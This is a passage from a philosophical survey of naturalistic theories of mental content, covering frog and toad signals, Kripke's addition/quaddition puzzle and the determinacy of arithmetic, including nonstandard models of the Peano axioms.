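A cell that responds to visual angle responds alike to a square and to one twice as wide at twice the distance, while a cell that responds to real size responds alike to equal squares at different distances, although they make different patterns on the retina. When Ewert varied the size and distance of squares that circled a freely moving toad, cells in the retina responded to the angle and cells in the midbrain responded to real size. Earlier experiments on immobilised toads had found that both kinds of cell responded to the angle, so size constancy seems to depend on the condition of the animal.

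No single retinal pattern corresponds to the response of a midbrain cell that tracks real size. But we could still describe the cell as responding to a long list of conditions, such as a 5.7° pattern with signs that the object is near, or a 2.9° pattern with signs that it is far. Schulte therefore added that a state represents its most natural normal cause, the one least like an arbitrary list. If several causes are equally natural, it represents the most immediate one. The toad in his example represents something red because the colour is as natural a cause as the potassium and more immediate.

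Garson has three objections. First, constancy mechanisms are only one way of getting the same state from many different stimuli. Dretske's argument covers every way, including those that produce states combining sight with hearing or touch, and Schulte gives no reason for considering only constancy mechanisms. Schulte could reply that he set out to explain only perception, but Garson prefers the more general theory. Second, Garson finds the naturalness requirement ad hoc because it rules out lists by stipulation, whereas Dretske's solution relies on the fact that some animals learn. Third, the choice between red and potassium has nothing to do with distality. Both are properties of the bug, so this is a vertical problem. Garson recommends adding Dretske's solution to Neander's theory.

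The last objection seems right. It also helps Neander, because her second condition then excludes the retina as intended, even if something else has to exclude potassium. The charge that naturalness is ad hoc is weaker. Lewis's reasons for thinking that natural properties are better suited to be contents don't depend on the toad case, so anyone who accepts them can use naturalness here without inventing a new principle. Dretske's alternative would also leave the content of toads' innate signals undetermined between an object of a certain size and a list of retinal patterns.

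### Accepting more than one content

Bergman suggests that the vertical problem may have no solution because the frog's signal is indeterminate. The frog responds to small, dark, moving things in order to catch flies, and catches flies in order to get food. A theory that adds nothing to the basic idea of teleosemantics allows all three as contents, and Bergman thinks this is correct.

This indeterminacy would be much milder than the kind that troubled Kripke, where any future use of a word fits what the speaker meant. The frog's history excludes helicopters and pellets and leaves a short, orderly list of candidate contents. Bergman (2021) compares this with vagueness. A vague word such as "bald" is still useful, and nobody could correctly apply it to a man with a full head of hair. Likewise, a talking frog could find a sentence useful even if it was indeterminate between "there is a fly over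 there" and "there is something small, dark and moving over there".

Bergman admits that the comparison with vagueness is imperfect. A pellet makes the signal true if it means "something small, dark and moving" and false if it means "food". A pale fly, if one ever set the signal off, would make it false on the first reading and true on the second. There might then be no candidate that everyone would accept as enough to make the signal true. Bergman (2024) concludes in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. He now proposes to judge theories that accept indeterminacy by the same two tests as any other theory of content: whether they account for the contents that people actually attribute, and whether they explain how content can set a standard of correctness, make sense of behaviour and go with information about the world.

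Bergman's main argument is that philosophers cannot even agree on which answer a theory should give. "Food" is a good answer if we want content to make sense of the frog's behaviour, but "small, dark and moving" is better if we want it to reflect what the frog can tell apart. He thinks both sides have identified something real, and that we lose nothing by saying the signal has several contents. Philosophers disagree about most things, so their disagreement is not strong evidence that there is no single answer. But here they agree about the frog's eyes, diet and evolution, and it is hard to say what further fact they could be missing.

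Artiga worries that if we let the frog's signal have several contents, we may have to say the same of many simple states in human brains. These states, such as those in the early stages of vision, never become thoughts, but cognitive scientists give them definite contents. A defender of phenomenal determinacy could welcome this indeterminacy, because Pitt holds that unconscious states represent indeterminately if they represent at all. Bergman therefore needs to show that human beliefs are different for a reason that does not involve experience.

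### From signals to concepts

None of these theories yet covers human concepts. Neander limits hers to sensory and perceptual states. Martínez and Artiga give sufficient conditions for a simple signal to have content, and both expect beliefs to need something more complicated. Martínez adds that contents as close to the senses as Neander's would probably be wrong for human beliefs.

Bergman treats beliefs differently because they have many possible causes and uses. The frog's signal has few of either. Frogs can learn a little, and Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that toads stop responding to a repeated dummy because this saves them from chasing leaves in the wind. But a frog cannot learn new ways to recognise flies or find new things to do with them.

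Bergman imagines a frog that can learn. It hears the pop of an air gun, swallows a hard pellet, and after a few such experiences no longer produces the signal when a small dark thing follows a pop. If the signal meant "something small, dark and moving", the frog would now be failing to notice things it used to represent correctly. Yet it has become better at finding food. Bergman thinks we should say that the signal represented flies, or edible things, all along and that the frog has learned to recognise them. Schulte has pointed out that the signal's content might instead change each time the frog learns something.

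Having many causes excludes contents that are too close to the senses, but it does not exclude "food" or "food that is not poisonous". To exclude those, Bergman turns to the uses of a belief. A walker who believes that there is a rabbit nearby may reach for a camera, hold back her dog, put a fence around her lettuces or tell a friend. The rabbit need not be edible for her to photograph it, or fertile for her to hold back the dog. These extra conditions matter for only some uses of the belief. Bergman argues that the content is the condition that helps the belief succeed however the walker uses it, which is simply that there is a rabbit nearby.

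Bergman calls this argument "somewhat impressionistic". He describes the processes that lead to and from a belief as inferences, and Pitt would object that a process is an inference only if the states involved already have content. Bergman can avoid this objection by speaking only of causes, since a brain state can have many causes and effects whether or not we call any of them an inference. The argument is more persuasive in this form, and it contains no mention of experience. If it is correct, the indeterminacy of a frog's signal gives us no reason to think that an unconscious system's belief would be indeterminate, provided that the belief had enough causes and uses.

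But the argument does not help with Quine's candidates, because the walker's photograph and fence succeed in the same circumstances whether her belief is about rabbits or rabbit stages. Neander's theory may even favour stages in perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Green objects that Neander's emphasis on causes implies that when we seem to see one thing move across a room, we represent only something in one place, then something in the next, and so on.

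## Addition or quaddition

Rabbits and rabbit stages always occur together, but addition and quaddition give different answers to 68 + 57. If the woman in Kripke's example is disposed to answer 125, that already counts against quaddition, which gives 5. But the sceptic can move the exception, as before, so that it begins at a number *N* too long for anyone to take in. A theory of what she means by "plus" has to go beyond her dispositions for sums above *N*, and depart from them when she makes a mistake.

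### The straightest rule that fits

Lewis came to this problem through a difficulty for his view that conventions about what people say fix what sentences mean. In *Meaning Without Use*, Lewis (1992) points out that almost all English sentences are more than a million words long, and nobody will ever say any of these. Convention therefore does not distinguish English from a language that gives the same meaning to every sentence people use and wildly different meanings to the rest.

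Lewis's solution is extrapolation. Use fixes the meanings of the sentences people actually use, these meanings fix the rules of the language, and the rules fix the meanings of all the other sentences. Lewis thought this obvious, but admitted that Kripke's sceptic had once deterred him from it, since many sets of rules fit the sentences people use. For example, someone could take an ordinary grammar of English and add that any expression containing the word "cabbage" more than forty times is a sentence meaning that God is great. Lewis calls such a grammar "bent" and the ones linguists propose "straight". Extrapolating means applying the same straight rules to the sentences people don't use. He had no guarantee that all the straight grammars that fit the used sentences would give the other sentences the same meanings, but thought it reasonable to hope they would.

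The same method can be applied to "plus". Two clauses are enough to define addition:

*x* + 0 = *x*
*x* + (the number after *y*) = the number after (*x* + *y*)

The obvious definition of quaddition uses these clauses and adds an exception for numbers from *N* upwards. Addition is therefore the straighter of the two functions that fit the woman's use. Similarly, Lewis had already argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that quaddition is a less eligible thing to intend because it is more disjunctive.

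Kripke had considered and rejected an appeal to simplicity in his 1982 book. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, simplicity may be a reason to believe one of them. But the sceptic denies that there is any fact about whether the woman meant addition or quaddition, rather than merely claiming that we lack the evidence to decide. Kripke argued that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses but cannot establish what fact they are about, and if there is no such fact, the simpler hypothesis is no truer than the other.

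A follower of Lewis can reply that straightness is part of what makes it the case that the woman means addition, rather than evidence for some further fact about what she means. She means addition because she uses "plus" in certain ways and addition is the straightest function that fits this use. The sceptic missed this because he looked only at her history and her mind, and neither contains the difference in straightness between addition and quaddition.

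In a footnote, Lewis applied this idea even to people whose brains contain a bent grammar, which departs from the straight one only for sentences too long to use. He thought that straight extrapolation would still give the right meanings, because otherwise linguists who extrapolate would be making risky guesses about the secret workings of the brain. By the same reasoning, a hidden quirk that would make the woman answer 5 for numbers above *N*, if she could ever get that far, would not stop "plus" from meaning addition. If straightness were only evidence about what is in her head, discovering the quirk would overturn the conclusion that she means addition.

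The reply answers Kripke's objection as he stated it, because it specifies a fact, and that fact does not involve experience. But it does not show that meaning consists in this fact, since a theorist like Williams's Crazy Cate could favour bent functions instead.

Straightness also has to be independent of our concepts. Lewis warned that anyone who uses straightness to explain meaning or the content of thought cannot define a straight rule as one that is short and simple in our language. The two clauses above favour addition only if "the number after" is itself straight. Lewis was willing to accept straightness as a basic distinction if necessary. But his examples of perfectly natural properties came from physics, and it is not obvious how charge and mass could make one function on numbers straighter than another.

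### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that the missing fact is a purpose. On her view, to make a mistake in following a rule is to fail to do what one had the purpose of doing. Any purpose that people put into words would itself need interpreting, so some purposes must guide people who do not represent them. Millikan holds that these are biological purposes, like the heart's purpose of pumping blood.

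Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He does not turn towards a female and follow her. He turns away and accelerates along a line that will meet her path. Females are all about the same size, so he first detects them at about 0.7 metres, and they cruise at about 8 metres per second. His own acceleration is also roughly constant. The turn he needs to make therefore depends only on *a*, the angle of her image from the centre of his view, and *v*, the speed of the image across his retina in degrees per second:

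turn = *a* − *v*/10 ± 180°

If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, *a* − *v*/10 is 50°, so he needs to turn 130° the other way. He has inherited a mechanism that makes him turn this way, almost certainly without calculating the angle. The mechanism spread because it brought males and females together, so following the formula is one of his biological purposes. The formula therefore determines what turn he is supposed to make, even for a combination of angle and speed that no hoverfly has ever met.

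Millikan then invents a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same except that the male stays at rest if the image is moving in a certain direction at between 500° and 510° per second. If no male has ever met a female at a speed in this range, both rules fit every successful chase in history. Millikan answers that the exception played no part in the males' success, just as a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because of the fur and not because it is fur-lined and red. She also imagines that every normal male has a blind spot for speeds in the range. The quoverfly rule then fits the flies' dispositions as well as their history, but she still denies that following it is their purpose, because staying at rest never helped any of them to breed.

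The geometry of the chase supports Millikan. A male who followed the formula at 505° per second would catch the female, and one who stayed at rest would miss her. But a sceptic could reinterpret the mechanism's purpose as well as its rule, saying that it is for catching females outside the gap and that nothing inside the gap counts as success or failure. This describes every ancestor's success just as accurately. Millikan can again dismiss "outside the gap" as an idle qualification, but only if catching females is a more natural kind of event than catching females outside the gap.

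Millikan acknowledges that her argument relies on a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, or between laws of nature and mere regularities, and says that defending it is a separate task. Selection history therefore separates the two rules only if we add naturalness, or laws that serve the same purpose. The distinction does not presuppose content, so her account is not circular, but it cannot replace Lewis's.

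People are not born with the purpose of adding, so Millikan also has to explain how learning creates new purposes. A rat that becomes ill a few hours after eating something will avoid anything that tastes the same. If it becomes ill after eating soap, it acquires the biological purpose of avoiding what tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever had that purpose before. She thinks people acquire the purpose of adding in the same way, through very general mechanisms for forming concepts and ordinary lessons in arithmetic.

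Millikan leaves it to psychologists to say what these mechanisms are. To those who ask how we know that we don't all mean quaddition, she replies that if we did, we would say so with the words "we all mean plus". That may be right, but we could truly say those words whichever function we had learned, so her reply does not show that on her theory we mean addition. Selection can explain why it was useful to learn to add small numbers, since someone who combines 68 sheep with 57 sheep will do better to expect 125 than 5. But nobody has ever gained anything from a sum above *N*. To cover those sums, the theory has to describe what people learned as a pattern that continues unchanged above *N*.

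### Adding column by column

Jared Warren, the critic of reference magnetism, tries to find enough dispositions to cover the large sums. His proposal is in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), and Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains how it works. Even if the woman has no immediate answer to 68 + 57, she is disposed to go through these steps:

1. Add 8 and 7 to get 15. Write 5 and carry 1.
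2. Add 6 and 5 to get 11, then add the 1 to get 12. Write 12 to the left of the 5.

The result is 125. Neither step involves a number as large as 57, so the exception in Kripke's original function never applies. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits, and the carried digit is always 0 or 1, so 200 small sums cover every column of every addition of two numbers.

If the numbers are above *N*, she will die before she finishes, but she is still disposed to carry out each step. Warren says a person has a "composite" disposition to give an answer if that answer would result from a series of linked dispositions, each of which the person has. In this sense, the woman is disposed to give the correct sum however long the numbers are.

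This improves on the suggestion that she would give the sum if she had a far bigger brain. Guardo compares that suggestion to saying that a diamond cup would break if someone struck it after changing its structure into that of glass, which is no guide to the cup as it is. But the woman's disposition to add 8 and 7 is a fact about her now. Warren's steps are also things she would do rather than instructions she has to interpret, so the sceptic cannot reinterpret "carry" as he reinterpreted "count".

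He might reinterpret the steps themselves, saying that she carries in the first trillion columns but not after that. This is false, because if someone showed her the digits from a later column along with a carried 1, she would still add the 1.

It is easier for the sceptic to bend the way the steps are linked. In a sum above *N*, nobody ever puts the results of all the columns together. The theorist does it for her, by writing them down in order. The sceptic can use a different rule, on which we write the results in order if a person could live long enough to do so and otherwise discard them and write 5. Every one of her dispositions stays the same, but the composite now yields quaddition. A defender will say that she puts the results in order in shorter sums, and that the sceptic has added an exception for longer ones. This is right, but it is Lewis's method of extrapolation by the straightest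 rule. The composite disposition therefore needs naturalness too. (Even then, it connects numerals with other numerals, and what the numerals refer to is a further question.)

### Who is making a mistake?

A man who regularly forgets to carry answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Chalmers notes that someone with the same dispositions might mean addition and reason badly, or mean another function and reason well. What makes this man a bad adder?

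Lewis allowed the rules we extrapolate from use to correct some of that use, as long as the corrections do not destroy the basis for the rules. The idea also applies to slips in arithmetic, though these were not his examples. If the man usually carries, addition fits most of his answers, and a function that fitted all of them would need a list of exceptions. If he never carries, "add each column and ignore what is left over" fits all his answers and is fairly straight. Naturalness is then not enough without facts about other people, such as those who taught him the word or those of his kind whose arithmetic is better.

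This case is easier to explain in terms of biological purposes. A blind male hoverfly cannot follow the formula, but Millikan says that following it is still one of his purposes. Similarly, the man may have acquired at school the purpose of adding, even if he has never carried correctly. We would need to know more about how people acquire such purposes to be sure.

Some defenders of dispositions say that the man is disposed to add but something prevents him from showing it, as packing material prevents a fragile vase from breaking. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that this cannot work in general, because some of the interfering factors are fairly permanent and internal to the person. Warren instead counts only answers that a person gives in the overwhelming majority of normal situations and tends to repeat when checking them. A situation is normal if nothing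 interferes with the person's general cognitive functioning.

Guardo asks why these dispositions should fix what someone means. The woman is disposed to say 125 when rested and perhaps 5 when drunk, and she has both dispositions now. Preferring the first because it gives the right answer would be circular, since the right answer depends on what she means. According to Berg's *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (2025), Warren appeals to the situations in which people's cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. This explains without circularity why having oxygen is normal and being drunk is not. But it also brings back biological function, so it requires a straight description of what the mechanisms are for.

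Berg also argues that Warren's test of rechecking fails to exclude a bent function. Suppose the woman keeps working out 68 + 57 and always gets 125. "Temporal quaddition" also gives 125, except on prime-numbered attempts, when it gives 5. Her answers conflict with it on 25 of the first 100 attempts but only about 8 per cent of the first million, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. Temporal quaddition therefore passes, because Warren requires only that conflicts become rarer in this way. If he required a perfect fit, her occasional slips would stop her from meaning addition. To allow for slips and still exclude temporal quaddition, he needs to say that an exception for prime-numbered attempts is bent.

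### What she should answer

Kripke's deepest objection was that if the woman means addition, she *should* answer 125. Guardo needs only a modest version, that she should answer 125 if she cares about mathematical truth. He objects that even if the dispositions Warren appeals to match addition perfectly, this does not explain why the answers she would give in normal situations are the ones she should give. Berg adds that Warren admits she may still make some errors in those situations. If her dispositions in those situations determine what she means, it is hard to see what makes these answers errors. Warren can treat a rare error as a departure from her general pattern, but not an error she makes every time.

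Her answers can fail to meet a standard, which is set by the straightest function on Lewis's view and by her own purpose on Millikan's. Neither standard gives her a reason to meet it. Millikan describes a rat that acquires the purpose of avoiding corn because it happened to fall ill after eating some, even though only corn could now save it from starving. Chalmers suggests that facts about what people should infer might help determine what they mean. That would put a genuine "should" into the account, but we would then need to know where it comes from.

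Kripke also wanted something in the woman's mind that guides her in new cases. Millikan says she is not trying to provide this, and Lewis's straight rules do not provide it either. They can make 125 the correct answer without giving the woman anything to consult before she writes it down.

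## Numbers and other abstract subject matter

A rule for getting from some numerals to others, such as column addition, does not specify what the numerals stand for. Rabbits cause the walker's thoughts about them by reflecting light into her eyes, but the number 27 reflects no light and has no effects. In a 1973 paper, Paul Benacerraf made the resulting problem about knowledge famous. If we learn about things through their effects on us, it is hard to see how we could know anything about numbers. Picollo and Waxman (2023), in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*, suggest that a more fundamental problem is how we can think and talk about numbers at all.

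Tracking relations cannot explain how thoughts represent numbers. Fodor's theory requires a law that 27 causes the symbol for 27, and Neander's allows a state to represent only what can affect it, but numbers don't cause anything. Dretske's definition of information fails because 7 + 5 = 12 is true in every possible situation. Its probability is already 1 before any signal arrives, so no signal can carry that information.

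Causes also helped to exclude interpretations on which "cat" refers to cherries. Button and Walsh (2015) observe in *Structure and Categoricity* that, for numbers, it is much less obvious what could make "27" refer to 27 and not to something else.

### Which objects are the numbers?

In 1965 Benacerraf discussed two ways of building the numbers out of sets. Both begin with the empty set, ∅. Ernst Zermelo made each later number the set whose only member is the number before it. John von Neumann made each number the set of all smaller numbers.

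| Number | Zermelo | Von Neumann |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {{∅}} | {∅, {∅}} |
| 3 | {{{∅}}} | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} |

Von Neumann and Zermelo both identify numbers with sets. For von Neumann, 1 is a member of 3, and for Zermelo it is not, yet every sentence of arithmetic has the same truth value on both versions. Naturalness does not clearly favour either, since Zermelo's step from one number to the next is simpler, but von Neumann's 3 has three members. The numbers need not be sets. Given enough objects, an interpreter can make "27" refer to anything, even Hazel the rabbit, by changing the interpretation of "the number after" to match.

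Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets, and not even objects. All that matters about 27 in arithmetic is its position in the series. Structuralists develop this idea by saying that arithmetic describes a structure, which many different series of objects can share. If arithmetic describes all these series equally, then "27" refers equally to the object in the 27 position of each series. Button and Walsh call this radical referential indeterminacy. Stewart Shapiro tries to avoid it by treating the positions in the structure as objects, so that "27" refers to one of them. But positions are abstract too, and Shapiro still has to explain why numerals refer to them and not to sets. Charles Parsons thinks that whether a number is a particular set depends on context. "2 = {{∅}}" is true when people are doing set theory in Zermelo's way, false when they are doing it in von Neumann's, and indeterminate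 when they are only doing arithmetic.

We lose little by accepting this indeterminacy. People who add have no opinion about whether 1 is a member of 3, and nothing they do with numbers depends on the answer. But the structuralist reply works only if they have the right structure in mind.

### Numbers after all the numbers

The usual first-order axioms for arithmetic, the Peano axioms, state that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. They also define addition and multiplication, and they include an induction principle for each formula of the language. This principle states that if 0 satisfies the formula, and whenever a number satisfies it, the next number does too, then every number satisfies it.

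These axioms seem to describe 0, 1, 2 and so on, and nothing else, but they also have nonstandard models, which contain extra numbers. The proof uses the compactness theorem, according to which a list of first-order sentences has a model if every finite selection from it has one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* gives a version that covers every true sentence of arithmetic as well as the axioms:

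1. List all the true sentences of arithmetic.
2. Introduce a new name, *c*, and add the sentences "0 < *c*", "1 < *c*", "2 < *c*" and so on.
3. Any finite selection from this list contains only finitely many of the new sentences. If the largest number they mention is a million, let *c* be a million and one. The ordinary numbers then make the whole selection true.
4. By compactness, some model makes the entire list true. In this model, *c* is larger than every ordinary number.

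The number before *c* is also larger than every ordinary number, as is the number before that, and so on, so the extra numbers have no first member. Induction does not rule them out because it applies only to formulas of the language, and no formula is true of exactly the ordinary numbers.

This indeterminacy is more serious than the choice between Zermelo and von Neumann, because it can affect which sentences are true. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some sentences undecided. For the Peano axioms, one such sentence states, in code, that no number encodes a proof of "0 = 1" from those axioms. If the axioms are consistent, there is no such proof, but in some nonstandard models an extra number encodes a "proof" that is infinitely long. If by "number" we mean whatever satisfies the axioms,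 nothing settles whether the coded sentence is true. Yet it seems obvious that there is a fact about whether "0 = 1" can be derived from the axioms.

### Stronger logic

One remedy is to apply induction to every set of numbers, whether or not a formula defines it. The set of ordinary numbers contains 0, and it contains the next number after each of its members. The stronger principle therefore implies that this set contains every number, so *c* does not exist. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that all interpretations of the strengthened axioms have the same structure.

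This result assumes that "every set" covers all sets of numbers. On Henkin interpretations, which logicians also study, the phrase may cover only some of them. If it leaves out the set of ordinary numbers, the result no longer rules out the extra numbers. A theory of content therefore has to explain what makes us mean all the sets by "every set". Speitel (2024), in *Securing Arithmetical Determinacy*, quotes Button and Walsh's conclusion in a 2018 book that this will always be at least as hard as explaining how we pick out the numbers.

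Lewis's answer to Putnam's "just more theory" reply does not help here, because it depends on having a constraint on what we mean. Someone who appeals to "every set" provides no such constraint and only names something else we would have to mean.

Parsons, Vann McGee and Shaughan Lavine propose that our commitment to induction is open-ended, meaning that it also covers any vocabulary we might add later. If we ever acquired a predicate true of exactly the ordinary numbers, induction would then rule out *c*. *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy* (Warren and Waxman 2016) reports critics' reply that open-ended induction amounts to a fragment of the logic of sets and can hardly do better than the whole of that logic. Parsons also relies on a proof that any two number series have the same structure, which speakers can carry out in their own language without first saying what "every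 set" covers. Picollo and Waxman argue that even if proofs like this explain how we pick out a unique structure, they do not make every arithmetical sentence determinately true or false. The proof is also valid on Henkin interpretations, including those with extra numbers.

*Satisfaction is not absolute* (2013) goes further in separating structure from truth by showing that two models of set theory can contain the same natural numbers and still differ in which arithmetical sentences they make true. But the shared numbers must then include nonstandard ones, beyond the ordinary 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the models differ only over "sentences" of nonstandard length. So if we have already established that our thoughts pick out the ordinary numbers, the result gives us little reason to doubt that ordinary sentences about them are determinate.

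Speitel tries to fix the meaning of "infinitely many" through the inferences people draw with it. In a nonstandard model there are infinitely many numbers below *c*, so we could exclude *c* by adding the axiom that no number has infinitely many numbers below it. Two rules are supposed to give the phrase its meaning:

- From "There are infinitely many *F*s", infer "There are at least *n* *F*s", for any *n*.
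- If some relation puts the *F*s in an order with a first member and no last, infer "There are infinitely many *F*s".

A student uses the rule about orderings when she learns that there is no largest prime and concludes that there are infinitely many primes. Speitel proves that, if the meaning of "infinitely many" depends only on which things there are, just one meaning makes both rules valid in every case.

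However, "every case" includes orderings for which we have no words. Suppose that in a nonstandard model "There are infinitely many *F*s" means only that no number is larger than all the *F*s. The new axiom is then true, because *c* is larger than all the numbers below it. Both rules also work for everything expressible in the language of arithmetic. Speitel replies that concepts need not be determinate before we reason with them, since the concepts of number and infinity can make each other precise. But this interpretation changes both concepts together, so something else has to favour the ordinary pair.

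Goodsell's *Arithmetic is Determinate* (2021) derives the determinacy of arithmetic in a logic of possibility and plural expressions such as "some things". This helps only if those expressions themselves have determinate meanings.

### Computers, clocks and naturalness

Warren and Waxman argue that arithmetic is probably not fully determinate. They say that if it were, either the world or our practice would have to explain why. They deny that abstract objects are essential to explaining what we mean, because they think no natural phenomenon needs such objects to explain it. They also think that a computer could in principle do anything people can. A computer could therefore list whatever theory of arithmetic our practice contains, and by Gödel's theorem that theory is incomplete. Warren and Waxman think this is the best argument for indeterminacy but do not claim that it is conclusive.

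A practice may settle more than the sceptic thinks. Suppose a computer checks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops if it finds a number with some property. The program may be very short, yet no general method can tell us, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If there is still a fact about whether it stops, then a simple procedure settles questions that no list of axioms answers. To deny this fact, the sceptic has to say that "ever" might include stopping after *c* steps, where *c* is larger than every ordinary whole number. The disagreement is therefore about what makes "finitely many steps" mean what it does.

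In 1998 Hartry Field proposed a physical answer to this. Suppose that time goes on forever and that only finitely many seconds separate any two events. Take a group of events that has an earliest and a latest member, and whose members are all at least a second apart. Any such group is finite, so there are finitely many *F*s if we can pair each *F* with a different event in one such group. We cannot pair the numbers below *c* in this way, so an axiom that every number has only finitely many numbers below it excludes *c*. If causal relations help to give "event" and "second" their meanings, they also help to determine the structure of the numbers, although numbers cause nothing.

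Field's proposal depends on cosmology, because if time ends, there is a limit to the size of these groups. Parsons also asks why we should be better at forming precise physical concepts than mathematical ones, especially since the physics in question relies on advanced mathematics. Field sympathised with such worries but wrote, "I don't know any other way to secure determinacy". Berry, in *Physical Possibility and Determinate Number Theory*, argues that determinate reference to physical possibility is enough, which might mean that arithmetic need not depend on how long time actually lasts.

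Naturalness offers another way to single out the ordinary numbers. Every nonstandard model contains a copy of them and adds more, so the ordinary structure is the smallest one that satisfies the axioms. Lewis's official measure of naturalness doesn't apply easily here, because we cannot define numbers in terms of mass and charge. But the extra numbers do make a structure objectively more complicated. Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no countable nonstandard model has both an addition and a multiplication that a computer could carry out.

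In *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, Button and Smith deny that the theorem explains how we grasp the ordinary numbers. If we say that by "plus" we mean something computable, the sceptic can ask what we mean by "computable", since its definition relies on the notion of finitely many steps. A defender of naturalness can instead use the theorem as a reason to think that the ordinary structure is simpler. On Lewis's view, simplicity helps to fix what we mean whether or not we have a word for it.

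Picollo and Waxman set this approach aside because they doubt that a naturalist can accept it, and because it seems to require structures to exist in their own right. Their doubts are reasonable, but someone who has already used naturalness to choose addition over quaddition relies on a similar judgement about which mathematical patterns are simple. The judgement also has to cover logical words. As Sud notes, following Williams, an interpreter can leave "real number" with its ordinary meaning and let "every" range over a much smaller collection. Naturalness excludes this interpretation only if the unrestricted meaning of "every" is more natural than the restricted one.

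### What counting is for

Numbers cause nothing, but it matters to an animal whether it faces one lion or three. Many animals and human infants can tell roughly how many things they see without counting, an ability psychologists call the approximate number sense. It depends on ratios, so it is much easier to tell 8 dots from 16 than 15 from 16. Teleosemantics can treat a brain state as having the function of responding to groups of about eight, just as it treats a toad's signal as having the function of responding to prey, but that does not explain how anyone thinks of exactly sixteen.

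Counting is more precise. Suppose a shepherd says the next word in a fixed series for each sheep that leaves the fold in the morning, then starts the series again as they return. If the second count ends on an earlier word, at least one sheep is missing. People keep up this practice because the last word corresponds to the number of sheep. Millikan's account of signals fits this case well because the correspondence follows a rule, as in the honeybee's dance. Each further word goes with one more sheep, so the rule gives "four thousand seven hundred and thirteen" a meaning even if nobody has counted a flock of that size. The theory does not need numbers to cause anything, since "There are 27 sheep" represents a fact about the flock.

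"27 is odd" might get its content from the inferences it supports, even though it is not about a flock of sheep. A shepherd with 27 sheep who buys 5 more can use 27 + 5 = 32 to work out that there are now 32 without counting again. On this view, the function of accepting the equation would be to lead from correct counts to other correct counts.

Papineau's formula cannot support this proposal on its own. It identifies a belief's content with the condition that ensures the success of the behaviour the belief guides. But true equations hold under all conditions, so the formula cannot distinguish 27 + 5 = 32 from any other truth of arithmetic. To distinguish them, we would have to assign functions to the parts of the equation, starting with the numerals people use in counting. It is also hard to find any practical success that depended on there being infinitely many primes.

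The history of counting doesn't exclude *c* either, since nobody has counted past all the ordinary numbers. Millikan could say that the extra numbers are idle, like the exception in the quoverfly rule, but this answer again relies on naturalness.

### From three shells to 167

Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, explains thoughts about large numbers in several steps. Pautz first imagines Lewis's Karl as an early human without language. Karl repeatedly lays three shells on the ground and strings them into a necklace. Seeing the shells gives him a reason to believe that there are three, and this belief makes sense of what he does, so the best interpretation assigns it to him.

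Now suppose some mechanism in Karl's brain makes him wave his arms whenever he faces a pile of exactly 167 shells. We could interpret him as believing that there are 167 shells and wanting to wave at piles of that size. But we could also interpret him as wrongly believing that there are 168 and wanting to wave at piles of 168. Nothing in his experience gives him a reason to believe one rather than the other. Pautz concludes that, without language, Karl can have exact beliefs about small numbers but only approximate beliefs about large ones.

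Pautz uses a similar case against theories that derive belief from tracking relations, which seem to imply that Karl has a belief about exactly 167 things. A defender could reply that a detector with one cause and one effect doesn't produce beliefs, as Bergman argued about the frog. Karl would also be wrong every time if his belief were about 168 things, so a rule that favoured true beliefs would exclude that interpretation. Pautz's point that Karl has no idea how many shells there are is still convincing, but it doesn't show that only conscious experience could have given him that idea.

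Language takes Karl further:

1. The first few number words get their meanings from beliefs that he and others already have about small groups.
2. Speakers intend each further word in the counting sequence to refer to the next number, and so reach numbers such as 10. In some systems people point to parts of the body, so that a big toe may stand for 29.
3. Once they can think about larger numbers, they can introduce a system of numerals, which lets them write down numbers that nobody will ever count to.
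4. They introduce "+", which means addition because that is the simplest rule that fits their use.

According to Pautz, Karl needs only to see or hear new symbols and become better at using them at each of these steps, without any new kind of experience. This contradicts the view that an experience of thinking fixes the content of thoughts about large numbers, although Pautz still holds that the beliefs about small groups depend on conscious perception.

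The counting sequence gives each numeral a definite place, but it does not settle what "every number" covers. Speakers intend the next word to refer to the next number, and a nonstandard model also satisfies that intention. Each word they reach refers to an ordinary number, and the model's extra numbers come after all the ordinary ones. Pautz therefore needs naturalness to settle what "every number" covers, as well as what "+" means.

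Some arithmetical sentences therefore have more secure content than others. Counting and perception determine how many shells there must be for "three" to apply, and the counting rule determines this for "167" if the rule continues in the natural way. They leave open which objects the numbers are, but this is harmless. Sentences about all numbers are determinate only if something makes "finitely many" determinate. Naturalness is the most general candidate, but nobody has yet supplied a measure of it for mathematical structures.

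### Words like "democracy"

Democracy is abstract in a different way from the number 27. Democracies have effects, since they hold elections and sign treaties, so a causal theorist can at least say that they cause thoughts about democracy. But democracies have little in common that anyone could see or hear, and most people learn the word by having it explained in other words.

Pautz proposes that such words get their meanings in layers. The lowest layer contains words for things Karl could already think about without language, such as people, actions, family relations and emotions. Speakers then introduce new words and are disposed to accept or reject sentences containing those words in situations they can describe with the old ones. Once the new words have meanings, speakers can use them to introduce others. For example, words for people and actions might help to introduce "vote" and "law",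 which might help to introduce "election", "government" and eventually "democracy". The new words need not have definitions in terms of the old ones. Pautz mentions "game", which people use easily although it is hard to define.

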